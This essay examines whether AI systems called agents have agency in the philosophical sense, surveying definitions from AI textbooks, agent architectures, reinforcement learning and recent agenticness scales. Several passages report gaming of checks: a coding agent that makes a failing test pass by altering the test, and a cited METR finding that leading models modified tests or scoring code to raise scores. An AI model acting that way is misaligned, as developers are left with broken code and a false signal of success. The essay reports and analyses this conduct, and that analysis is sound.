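# Whether an AI agent can exist without agency: what "agent" means in AI research and in philosophy

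## What the question asks

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, an agent is a system that takes in observations and selects actions, usually toward a goal. Examples include programs that play board games, robots that clean floors, and language models that run in a loop, use software tools and read the results. Much of philosophy uses "agency" to mean something more demanding, the capacity to act intentionally, which is roughly to do things on purpose and for reasons. The question is whether a system can be an agent in the first sense without having agency in the second.

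An agent without agency sounds like a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as "a being with the capacity to act" and agency as the exercise of that capacity, so an agent would lack agency only while it was idle. Luca Ferrero's *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* gives the example of a person who is temporarily unconscious and so has the capacity without using it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025), by the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton, uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. Under these definitions, every agent is capable of agency.

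The contradiction disappears if "agent" has its technical sense, a system that maps observations to actions, and "agency" has its standard philosophical sense, the capacity to act intentionally. The technical definition does not mention intentions, so a system could meet it without having any, much as a company can be a legal person without being a human being. People already use the words this way. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews, for an audience of software engineers, 33 philosophical papers on the ethics of AI agents. It notes that software engineers call a program an agent if it can act by itself, while philosophers connect agency with intentional action and states of mind.

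Separate definitions show that the question makes sense, but they don't answer it, because two descriptions can differ in meaning and still fit exactly the same things. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" mean different things, yet every creature with one organ has the other. It could turn out that nothing selects actions skilfully across many situations unless it also has intentions. Then only very simple systems would fit one definition of "agent" but not the other.

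### Three everyday meanings of "agent"

Ordinary English also complicates the question, because "agent" had several meanings long before AI researchers adopted the word. It comes from the Latin *agere*, "to drive, act, do", according to Merriam-Webster's *Agent*, and its meanings have diverged somewhat.

The word "agent" can simply mean a cause. Chemists speak of an oxidising agent, and vinegar is the agent that curdles milk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency allows for a very broad usage on which agency is "virtually everywhere", because any two things in a causal relationship act on each other. In that sense, every computer program and every falling rock is an agent.

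An agent can also be a representative, such as an estate agent who sells a house for its owner. Software that books a flight for a customer seems to fit this meaning, though it may not be an agent in law. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, traced the definitions of software agents of the time to two common uses of the word: one who acts, and one who acts in place of another with permission. They pointed out that someone who acts in place of another is still acting. Calling a program a representative therefore doesn't explain what it means for the program to act.

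The dispute about AI agents concerns agents in the sense of doers. A fire is active when it burns a log, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, ants that build a nest and a cat that stalks a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. Human beings also do things intentionally, such as protesting against an injustice or knitting a sweater, and a long philosophical tradition sets these apart from what other animals do. Nobody doubts that AI agents cause things, and much of the disagreement is over whether they are closer to the fire, the cat or a person acting intentionally.

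### A live question between two fields

Philosophers and AI researchers were still discussing this question in 2026. On 22 May, IVADO, an interdisciplinary AI consortium in Montreal, held a one-day symposium with eleven panellists from philosophy, computer science and neighbouring fields. The McGill philosopher Daniel Weinstock opened it by asking whether philosophers and AI researchers mean the same thing by "agency", according to Facal's conference report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (2026). IVADO organised the symposium because people mix technical and philosophical language in public debate, and sometimes in scientific debate, when they attribute "decisions", "choices" and even "intentions" to AI, according to its announcement, also titled *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*.

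One of the four panels asked what the minimal conditions of artificial agency are. Another asked whether agency needs consciousness or whether the right behaviour is enough. A panel on vocabulary asked whether ideas such as deliberation and acting for reasons can be translated into computer scientists' formal frameworks. The last asked whether an observer can identify an agent from outside or needs access to its internal workings. The hosts said in their closing remarks that they had wanted to start a dialogue and had not expected to resolve the matter in a day.

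### Three questions

The spread of those panels suggests how many disputes fit under one title. At least three are worth keeping apart, because people who seem to disagree about AI agents are sometimes answering different ones:

1. Can a system meet AI's definition of an agent and fail philosophy's definition of agency?
2. Can a system act toward goals without having intentions?
3. Can a system have intentions without consciousness or moral responsibility?

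By definition alone, an AI agent can exist without agency if "agent" is defined broadly enough. If mapping observations to actions is sufficient, a device with one sensor and one switch is an agent, though hardly anyone believes it has intentions. This example shows how broad the definition is, but it is almost no help in deciding whether a system that can write software has agency.

Whether something can act toward goals without intentions is harder to judge, because both "acting toward goals" and "without intentions" need defining. Ferrero describes goal-directed movement as a pattern of behaviour in which the agent acts in ways that bring the goal closer, tries to get around obstacles, persists through setbacks and stops when it reaches the goal. But he notes that a physical system that settles into an equilibrium, such as a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, can also seem to persist.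 So it is unclear whether outward behaviour can ever establish that a system has a goal, or whether the system must also represent the goal internally.

An intention requires more than this pattern. It is a commitment to do something, which guides conduct and further planning. A person who intends to catch an early train sets an alarm, packs the night before, turns down a late dinner and avoids making other plans for that hour. But philosophers do not always use "intentional" so strictly. Ferrero separates a weak reading, on which it means little more than purposive, from a strong one that involves understanding goals as goals, knowing what one is doing, planning, and being willing to give reasons. Nearly all goal-directed action is intentional on the weak reading, while most animals pursue goals without acting intentionally in the strong sense. A yes or no answer therefore means little unless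 the speaker specifies which reading is meant.

The remaining question combines two things that might be missing, responsibility and consciousness, and something can lack one without the other. A dog that chases someone down the street may have reasons, Ferrero observes, but it is not aware of them as reasons, so nobody can sensibly ask it for a justification or hold it accountable. The dog acts, but it isn't responsible for what it does. Most people take dogs to be conscious, though, so whether something with no experiences could intend anything needs a separate argument.

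Two people can agree that a language model is nothing like a person and still disagree about much else. One may think it has no intentions, while the other may think it has many intentions but no experiences.

### Intention and intentionality

The similarity between the words "intentionality" and "intention" makes these questions harder to follow. In philosophy, intentionality is the property of being about something. Franz Brentano introduced the idea into modern philosophy in the last quarter of the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on intentionality traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and compares the mind to a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have intentionality. A woman who believes that it is raining has a belief about the weather, but she need not intend to do anything about it.

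Intentions are about what a person is going to do, so they all have intentionality, but they also have a distinctive part in bringing actions about. Many states with intentionality are not intentions. A state can also be about something that doesn't exist, as when people admire Sherlock Holmes. Goals depend on this, since a goal is usually a state of affairs that has not come about yet.

The adjective "intentional" corresponds to both "intention" and "intentionality". An intentional action is one done with an intention, whereas an intentional state, in philosophers' usage, is a state that is about something. The ambiguity matters for evidence about AI. If researchers found a pattern inside a game-playing program that reliably tracks which stones are in danger, they would have an argument that the program has states about the board, but not yet that it intends to save the stones. Something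 can be about a thing without acting at all, as a road map is about a city.

### Defining a state by its function

Most accounts of action begin with beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how its owner would like them to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who believes that it is going to rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. His belief doesn't lead to any fixed behaviour, because what he does also depends on what else he believes and wants.

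Functionalism is the view that these connections make a state the kind of state it is. In a deliberately simple example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on functionalism defines pain as the state that injury usually causes, that makes the sufferer believe the body has been harmed and want the state to end, and that leads to wincing unless a stronger desire intervenes. The definition does not specify what the state consists of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) uses the example of a mousetrap: anything that traps or kills mice might count as one, whether it works by spring or by glue.

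An early form of the view borrowed its notation from computing. It described a mind by a table of rules, each with the form:

*If the system is in state Sᵢ and receives input Iⱼ, it goes into state Sₖ and produces output Oₗ.*

Gene's case shows how the rule works. Given a forecast of rain, a system that wants to stay dry takes an umbrella, while one that doesn't mind getting wet leaves without one. Functionalism differs from the older behaviourist idea that having a mental state is just being disposed to behave in a certain way, because its rule includes an internal state as well as an input and an output. A skilled actor can moan and clutch his jaw without having toothache. On the functionalist view, he doesn't have toothache because the state that produces his moaning has the wrong causes and the wrong effects on his other states.

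Agency can be treated the same way. Functional agency is agency defined only by what a system's states do and how the system behaves, regardless of what it is made of or whether it has experiences. Such a definition doesn't exclude computers, but a program that produces the right sentences could still fail to meet it if its states play the wrong roles. A philosopher who thinks that intending requires consciousness will deny that functional agency is real agency, but can still agree that a particular machine has functional agency.

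### Four examples

Comparing four systems makes the differences easier to see. The systems vary enough that a single definition of agency is unlikely to classify them all the same way.

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting that somebody else chose, and switches the heating on or off. It takes in an observation and selects an action, and the action changes what it will measure next. Chai and Railton discuss a similar device, the motion-sensitive light switch, which starts one of a fixed set of responses when a stimulus arrives. They are willing to call this a minimal dimension of agency, but add that people do not think of such devices as having much agency.

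A bacterium such as *E. coli* swims in short runs and tumbles between them to change direction. It tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising, so overall it drifts toward the food. It has no nervous system, and few people would say it has beliefs. But nobody gave it a setting, as people do with the thermostat. It also dies if it fails to find food, whereas the thermostat's survival does not depend on whether the room is warm.

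The next example, a neural network that plays the board game Go, has skill. The closest well-known system is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go at championship level by playing against itself and, as Chai and Railton recount, came up with entirely novel moves. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations before it chooses a move, but the example here uses only the network. The network assigns a probability to each legal move in a given position, and the program plays the most likely one. It can play well, and to an opponent it looks determined to win. But it does not examine any future lines of play before it moves, and any foresight in its moves comes from training.

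The case closest to current practice is a language-model agent that fixes code. A software test is a short program that runs another program and fails if the result is wrong. A developer tells the agent to make a failing test pass. The language model reads the files and writes an edit. The surrounding software applies the edit, runs the test, and returns the outcome to the model as text. This repeats until the test passes or the agent stops.

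The agent can succeed by repairing the fault or by altering the test so that it no longer detects the fault. In a 2025 report, Sydney Von Arx and others at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that leading models had modified tests or scoring code to raise their scores. Cheong and colleagues, who cite the report, leave open whether this counts as deception in the philosophical sense, but advise reviewers to check for changed tests either way.

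It is harder to say what the agent was doing when it changed the test. It may have written a plan that then shaped each edit, which is much of what an intention does for a person. Or the plan may have had little influence on the edits, in which case it would only superficially resemble an intention, though the developer would see a passing test either way.

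## How AI research defines an agent

AI researchers have used the word "agent" since the 1970s and have defined it in many ways. Most of their definitions don't require intention, so under those definitions, calling a coding system an agent doesn't settle whether it acted intentionally when it altered a test instead of fixing the bug. One influential agent design does have a component called an intention, and many recent definitions use a scale instead of a yes-or-no test.

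### Perceiving and acting

The standard textbook definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through actuators. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and writes files.

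Russell and Norvig call whatever the agent perceives at one moment a percept. What it does next can depend on everything it has perceived so far, so they describe its behaviour with an agent function, which assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides based on the textbook, writes the function as:

f : P∗ → A

Here P∗ is the set of possible percept histories and A is the set of actions. The slides list thermostats as agents, alongside humans and robots.

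The textbook's example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty, which makes four possible percepts. Under one simple agent function, the cleaner sucks if the square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. A table of this function needs a row for every percept history, so it has 4 rows for the first step, 16 for the second and 64 for the third. For chess, such a table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms. Russell and Norvig conclude that AI researchers have to find small programs that behave as the table would. They object to the table because of its size, but they still call a program that only looks up its answers a "table-driven agent" and accept that it would do what its designer wanted.

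Russell and Norvig acknowledge that the definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which could be seen as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =". They add that this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They offer the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents, so a philosopher who insists that a calculator isn't really an agent doesn't contradict them. They take the same approach to whether a taxi program should treat another car as an agent or as an object. It should treat the car as an agent if the car's behaviour is best described as maximising some measure that depends on what the taxi does.

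A rational agent has to meet a higher standard. It always selects the action that is expected to score highest on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. A designer typically picks the measure, which scores what happens in the environment. If the designer scores a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it collects, the rational behaviour is to clean the floor, dump the dirt and clean again. The two-square cleaner, which has no memory, is rational if it earns a point for every clean square at every step. If it also loses a point for each move, it is irrational, because it keeps moving between the squares after both are clean.

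Rationality in this sense means succeeding by a standard that the agent may know nothing about. David Poole and Alan Mackworth use the example of a thermostat in *Agents Situated in Environments*, a chapter of another textbook. A thermostat has built-in preferences, such as keeping the room pleasant, but it "arguably does not know these are its preferences". Poole and Mackworth add that an agent's preferences are often those of its designer.

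Russell and Norvig expect a rational agent to learn from what it perceives, and they say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead. They give the example of a female sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, leaves it outside and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and she will do so dozens of times without changing the plan. Evolution supplied the plan, as a designer would for an artificial agent, and the wasp does not learn from its failure. She still counts as an agent under the textbook's definitions, so an agent can have very little autonomy and need not have intentions.

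### Planning

A planning program has an explicit goal, which the two-square cleaner lacks. Planning starts with a description of the possible states of the world. In the vacuum world, a state consists of the cleaner's location and whether each square is dirty, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. An action changes one state into another, and its description includes the conditions under which it works. A goal is a condition that some states meet, such as both squares being clean. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that meets the goal.

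Suppose the cleaner starts in A and both squares are dirty. Cleaning both takes at least three actions, and of the 27 possible three-action sequences of Left, Right and Suck, only Suck, Right, Suck works. A planner can find it by trying out the actions on its description of the world before the cleaner moves. If the user changes the goal so that only square A must be clean and the cleaner must end in B, the same program produces a different plan, Suck, Right. To redirect the simple cleaner, somebody would have to rewrite its rules.

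A planner's goal therefore has some of the same functions as a person's goal. But an intention involves commitment as well as a plan. A chess player may work out ten plans and intend to follow only one, and a planning program may produce a plan that no machine ever carries out.

### Intentions inside a program

In the 1990s, Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, a software design that draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of intentions as commitments to plans. A BDI program stores beliefs, which are statements it currently treats as true. Its desires are outcomes it could pursue. It also has a library of plans, which a programmer has usually written in advance. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which it applies, and the steps to carry out. The program's intentions are the plans it has adopted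 but not yet finished.

The program then runs through a loop, which in simplified form is:

1. Read any new events and update the beliefs.
2. Find the plans in the library whose trigger matches an event and whose conditions hold according to the beliefs.
3. Choose among them.
4. Add the chosen plan to the intentions.
5. Carry out the next step of an intention.
6. Drop any intention that has succeeded or become impossible, and start again.

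Suppose a delivery robot receives a request to take a parcel to an upstairs office. Two plans match the request, one using the lift and the other a ramp. The robot believes the lift is working, so it adopts the lift plan. The first step, getting to the lift, is itself a small goal, so the program searches the plan library again, finds a plan for crossing the lobby and places it on top of the lift plan. Once the robot has crossed the lobby, the program removes the lobby plan and resumes the lift plan where it left off. If a notice arrives that the lift has broken down, the program drops the lift plan and considers the ramp.

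The robot's intention to deliver the parcel is this stack of half-finished plans, together with a record of which step comes next. Like a person's intention, it persists from one moment to the next, controls what the robot does, and saves the robot from reconsidering the whole delivery at every step. Rao and Georgeff also described different degrees of commitment. A "blindly committed" agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A "single-minded" agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an "open-minded" one gives up if it no longer has the goal.

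Whether the stack is a real intention depends on what else an intention needs. A functionalist could argue that it plays the right role, at least crudely. Someone who thinks that intending requires understanding or experience will say that the programmers have applied the word to something that isn't an intention. The label doesn't settle the question, since renaming the stack "to-do list" wouldn't change the robot's behaviour. Deleting the stack would stop the delivery, which is better evidence that it does some of what an intention does. Either way, Rao and Georgeff made intention part of one design but didn't show that every agent must have one.

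### Weak and strong notions

By the mid-1990s, researchers were using "agent" both for programs that had such states and for programs that didn't. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings made room for both in a 1995 survey, *Intelligent Agents: Theory and Practice*, by separating a weak notion of agency from a stronger one. As Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, summarises the survey, the weak notion has four elements:

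- autonomy, or working without direct human intervention
- social ability, or interacting with other agents
- reactivity, or responding to changes in good time
- proactiveness, or taking the initiative in pursuit of a goal

The stronger notion adds properties that people usually ascribe to human beings, including knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings counted a system as an agent in this sense if its designers either built it with such concepts or merely conceived of it in those terms. So a program could qualify because of how its designers think about it, even if nothing inside it corresponds to an intention.

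A thermostat probably doesn't meet even the weak notion of an agent. It works on its own and reacts to changes, but it hardly takes the initiative, and it doesn't deal with other agents unless we stretch the term. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) defends the older literature and lists these same four properties as the marks of an intelligent agent, yet he also uses a thermostat as an example of an agent. He says that it perceives the temperature, "decides" (his quotation marks) whether it matches the setting, and acts. Even careful writers use both a definition that a thermostat meets and one that it probably doesn't.

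Wooldridge and Jennings didn't think the lack of an agreed definition was necessarily a problem, but they warned, in a passage that Bent quotes, that without discussion "agent might become a noise term". Botti thinks something similar has since happened to "agentic", which he regards as mostly a new label for systems researchers had long called agents. He traces its prominence to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who used it for people's capacity to act intentionally and control their environment. In that strict sense, calling a system "agentic AI" is a much stronger claim than calling it an "AI agent", though companies often use the two terms interchangeably.

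### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives the loop of perceiving and acting a precise mathematical form. In this branch of AI, a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, formalise the problem as a Markov decision process, which they set out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step t, the agent receives the state of the environment, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state, Sₜ₊₁. One function describes how the environment responds:

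p(s′, r | s, a) = Pr{Sₜ₊₁ = s′, Rₜ₊₁ = r | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a}

This is the probability of arriving in state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. The process is "Markov" because the present state includes everything about the past that affects the future.

The agent's side of the process is its policy, the rule by which it selects actions:

π(a | s) = Pr{Aₜ = a | Sₜ = s}

The agent tries to maximise its expected return, which is the sum of its future rewards:

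Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81 to the return.

In this formalism, the reward defines the agent's goal, and intentions don't appear. Sutton and Barto hypothesise that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In a footnote, they explain that they write "agent", "environment" and "action" where engineers would write "controller", "controlled system" and "control signal", because more readers will understand those words. The equations would hold with either set of terms.

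Sutton and Barto also count as environment anything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily. This usually includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors, or an animal's muscles and skeleton, so the agent is not the whole robot, as people tend to assume. The agent can send a signal to a motor, for example, but it can't make the motor turn at any speed whatever. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, so an agent may fully understand its environment without controlling it, just as a person may know exactly how a Rubik's Cube works and still be unable to solve it.

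The reward is also outside the boundary, even if a chip inside the robot computes it. Sutton and Barto put it there because it defines the task. If the agent could set its own reward, it could award itself the highest number and there would be no task left. Russell and Norvig similarly score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own performance, since an agent could otherwise become perfectly rational by deluding itself. The coding agent that edits its test shows how this problem can arise in practice. The developer thought of the test as a fixed part of the task, but the agent had permission to change the file.

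The boundary between agent and environment can also move. One robot may contain several agents, such as one that decides where to go and another that works the wheels, and the first agent's decisions are part of the second's environment. According to Sutton and Barto, the choice of states, actions and rewards determines where the boundary lies. Because a person makes that choice, some critics doubt that the boundary marks anything real.

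### A thermostat as a decision process

Sutton and Barto illustrate the formalism with a can-collecting robot that has only two battery levels. A simpler example is a thermostat in a room that is either cold or warm, with heating that is either on or off for each ten-minute step. If the room is cold, it becomes warm with probability 0.8 when the heating is on and stays cold when it is off. If the room is warm, it stays warm when the heating is on and stays warm with probability 0.8 when it is off. Each step that ends with a warm room earns 1 point, and each step of heating subtracts 0.5. The discount rate is 0.9.

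The thermostat's policy is a table with two rows: heat if cold, don't heat if warm. Its expected return from each state, v, is the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted return from wherever that step leads:

v(cold) = (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.9 × [0.8 v(warm) + 0.2 v(cold)]

v(warm) = 0.8 + 0.9 × [0.8 v(warm) + 0.2 v(cold)]

The solution is v(cold) = 6.6 and v(warm) = 7.1. Two states and two actions allow only four fixed tables, and the same method gives the returns for the other three.

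| Policy | Return from cold | Return from warm |
|---|---|---|
| Heat when cold, off when warm | 6.6 | 7.1 |
| Always heat | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Never heat | 0 | 2.9 |
| Off when cold, heat when warm | 0 | 5.0 |

The thermostat has the best possible policy for this task. It receives states, selects actions and maximises its expected return, so it fits the formal description of an agent. But it consists of two fixed rules. It doesn't represent the future, compare options or contain the numbers in the table above, which somebody else worked out.

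The thermostat doesn't contain its goal either. Suppose the same device controls a wine cellar, where each step that ends cold earns the point and a warm room earns nothing. From a cold start, the thermostat's return is now 0.6, whereas never heating would earn 10. The device hasn't changed, but it has gone from an excellent agent to a very poor one because the goal was part of how somebody described the task.

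One objection to calling the thermostat an agent is that it never learns, whereas Sutton and Barto introduce the agent as "the learner and decision maker". But a policy in their formalism is only a mapping from states to actions, and it doesn't have to change. A learning program could start with random rules and end up with the same rules as the thermostat. If its owner then switched off the learning, the two would behave identically in every situation. It would be odd to say that one of them is an agent because of its history, though someone who thinks learning is essential could reply that the program stopped being an agent when its owner switched the learning off. Even if an agent must learn, showing that a system learns would leave open whether it intends anything.

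### Language-model agents

In recent years, "AI agent" has usually meant a language model that runs in a loop and uses software tools, and newer definitions mostly concern who decides what happens next. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defined agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" (quoted in Bent) and keep control over how they accomplish tasks. Anthropic contrasts agents with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance. A workflow for customer complaints might always classify the message and then draft a reply. An agent could look up the order, ask the customer a question or skip the classification, depending on what it finds.

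Here, "direct" and "control" mean that the model's output, not the programmer's code, determines the next step, though the words may suggest intention. A model could meet this definition by reacting to each result as it arrives, without being committed to any later step. A plainer definition, which Bent also quotes, comes from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents. It requires only that the system use a language model to decide the application's "control flow", the order in which a program's steps run.

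Researchers concerned with the risks of such systems have preferred to treat being an agent as a matter of degree. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined a system's "agenticness" as the degree to which it can adapt to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision. Its four components are goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. A chatbot that answers one question would score low on most of these, while an assistant that organises a conference would score much higher.

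In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), Alan Chan and colleagues also proposed four characteristics that make a system more agentic: it can achieve a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human in between, it acts as though it had a goal, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. They added that recognising agency in such a system doesn't take responsibility away from the people behind it, so they could call a system highly agentic without treating it as answerable for what it does.

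Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) describe agents using scales of autonomy, efficacy (how much they can affect their environment), goal complexity and generality. Lassiter and Bent (2026) reproduce several of these scales in *Defining AI Agents*. The autonomy scale has five levels, from a system that can carry out a single automated task while somebody oversees the rest to one that performs every task without oversight. Generality ranges from mastery of one task, such as a single game, to the full range of human cognitive tasks. A network that plays brilliant Go but does nothing else would therefore score very low on generality.

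The scale for goal complexity comes closest to intention. An agent in the middle of the scale can break a complex goal into subgoals, and one at the top can generate its own goals without limit. But an agent having its own goals is different from it having intentions. An employee who carries out a manager's instructions acts intentionally, although the goal came from someone else. A system could also generate new goals without committing to any of them. An investigator could not use any of these scales to determine whether the coding agent intended to alter the test, though a high score might make the question more pressing.

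### Attempts to tighten the definition

Bent argues that the word "agent" has become too vague to be useful. She compares two papers from the same AI conference, both with "agents" in the title. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. The other trains agents by reinforcement learning to play games such as hide-and-seek. The methods have little in common, and researchers may learn nothing about one kind of agent from a benchmark for the other. She also worries that policymakers will base rules on incomplete or obsolete definitions.

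Her remedy starts with three minimum requirements. An agent must change its environment in a lasting and measurable way. It must pursue goals through planning in several steps and adapt them to the environment, so a system that merely reacts doesn't qualify. It must also keep and update a record of its environment's state across interactions. Systems that meet these requirements can then be rated on five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (consistent operation over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

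Bent's requirements rule out simple chatbots and basic classifiers. They would also rule out the thermostat and the two-square vacuum cleaner. The Go network would probably fail too, because it doesn't plan and keeps no record between moves except the board position. The coding agent has a good chance of passing, since it changes files and keeps track of what it has tried. But Bent calls language models with tools an edge case, and says the verdict depends on details such as whether their behaviour is goal-directed "beyond simple pattern matching". She doesn't say how to tell goal-directed behaviour from pattern matching.

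She also applies the threshold unevenly. She excludes older expert systems, which answer questions from stored rules, partly because they don't learn, although learning isn't one of her three requirements. Yet a standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, though she says it can't improve through experience either.

Bent deliberately leaves intention out of her minimum requirements. She avoids the word "agency" because of its philosophical weight and uses "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the characteristics commonly associated with an agent. She wants a vocabulary for systems that people call agents, whether or not they meet the deeper criteria of agency. Under her framework, a system can therefore be an agent without having agency in the standard sense.

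*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "agency" and acknowledges that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for it than people do when discussing human beings. The paper defines "functional agency" more narrowly than a functionalist philosopher would. A system has functional agency if it generates actions toward an objective, represents how its actions relate to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because it has no model of outcomes and can't adapt. An autonomous car does, because it models how steering and braking affect its position and speed.

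Miehling and colleagues, however, credit a language model with the most basic kind of outcome model because it has learned correlations between prompts and responses. It is doubtful that such correlations represent what an action would bring about, since a person can know which reply usually follows a question without knowing what effect the reply will have. Miehling and colleagues also limit functional agency to choosing the means to a specified goal, so the system doesn't have to choose the goal itself.

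### The 2026 compendium

In 2026, Lassiter and Bent returned to the five dimensions and collected ways to measure each. They also found disagreement over what an agent is. OpenAI now defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which returns to the everyday sense of an agent as a representative, while Anthropic's definition concerns control over the process. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues reserves the word "agent" for its top level, a fully autonomous AI, and Lassiter and Bent point out that most AI agents would not qualify.

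They argue that this confusion affects users, and cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which people were unsure what agents could do and when to take over from them. Some hesitated to give instructions because they couldn't tell how far the agent would go. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't show that inconsistent definitions caused the uncertainty. People might be just as unsure if every company described agents in the same words.

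The compendium also shows how much a rating can depend on deployment. Lassiter and Bent report that Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that designers can set an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. Feng and colleagues rate autonomy by the user's role, from an operator who makes the long-term plans to an observer who can only monitor the agent. A company could move a coding agent up this scale by no longer requiring approval for each edit. The agent would become more autonomous in this sense without any change in its beliefs, goals or intentions, if it has any.

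The measures also include intention, under the name "intentionality". Lassiter and Bent treat it as one component of goal-directed behaviour and adopt a definition by Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), who describe it as a "behavioral profile" and grade it with the Functional Intentionality Test. Here the word means acting with intent, which has little to do with the property of being about something that philosophers call intentionality. Intent in this sense comes in degrees, and a system doesn't have to reach any particular level of it to be an agent.

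Another of the compendium's measures, plan adherence, compares an agent's actions with a reference plan step by step and gives the proportion that match. If three of the agent's first four actions match the corresponding steps of a four-step plan, the score is 0.75. The score doesn't establish whether a plan works as an intention. An evaluator may have written the reference plan, in which case the score shows only how closely the agent did what the evaluator expected. Even if the agent wrote the plan itself, a perfect match wouldn't prove that the plan guided its actions, because it might have taken the same steps without the plan.

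The compendium also doesn't fully match the requirements in Bent's earlier paper, although the two papers share an author and a framework. It lists reactive systems, which respond to stimuli by fixed rules, as one of three common agent architectures, whereas her 2025 paper says that purely reactive systems aren't agents.

The table below compares what the definitions require. "Degree" means having more of the property makes a system more of an agent, with no fixed minimum. A dash means the definition doesn't separately require the property. "Independence" covers working without close human supervision, which is not what Russell and Norvig mean by autonomy.

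| Definition | Goal | Planning or prediction | Learning or adaptation | Independence | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig: agent | – | – | – | – | – |
| Russell and Norvig: rational agent | Performance measure | – | Where it improves expected performance | – | – |
| Rao and Georgeff: BDI | Yes | Selects stored plans | Updates beliefs | – | Yes, as adopted plans |
| Wooldridge and Jennings: weak notion | Yes | – | Responds to changes | Yes | – |
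| Wooldridge and Jennings: stronger notion | Yes | – | Responds to changes | Yes | Yes, in design or description |
| Sutton and Barto | Reward | – | Called a learner, but the policy may be fixed | – | – |
| Anthropic | A task | – | Directs its process dynamically | Controls how it does the task | – |
| Shavit and colleagues | Degree | – | Degree | Degree | – |
| Chan and colleagues | Degree | Degree | – | Degree | – |
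| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Degree | Degree, through subgoals | – | Degree | – |
| Bent | Yes | Yes | Goals must adapt; learning by degree | Degree | – |
| Miehling and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Lassiter and Bent | Degree | Degree | Degree | Degree | Degree, as a behavioural profile |

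## The argument that agency requires intention

The standard philosophical account of agency starts with intention, which most AI definitions of an agent leave out. That account comes mainly from Elizabeth Anscombe, Donald Davidson and Michael Bratman. Anscombe described what sets intentional actions apart from other things people do, Davidson what causes them, and Bratman what an intention does before anyone acts on it. A few of their disagreements affect whether a machine could qualify as an agent.

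### Anscombe's question

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense of a request for a reason for acting, not just a cause. A man who jumps at a loud bang can say what startled him, but he didn't jump in order to achieve anything. In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is pumping water into the supply of a house. If asked why, he might say that he is filling the tank, and that he is doing so to poison the people inside. Each answer describes the same arm movements in terms of a further aim.

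The question doesn't apply if the man didn't know he was doing the thing. For example, someone sawing a plank may not realise that it belongs to Smith. He is intentionally sawing a plank, but he isn't intentionally sawing Smith's plank. So the same action can be intentional under one description and not under another.

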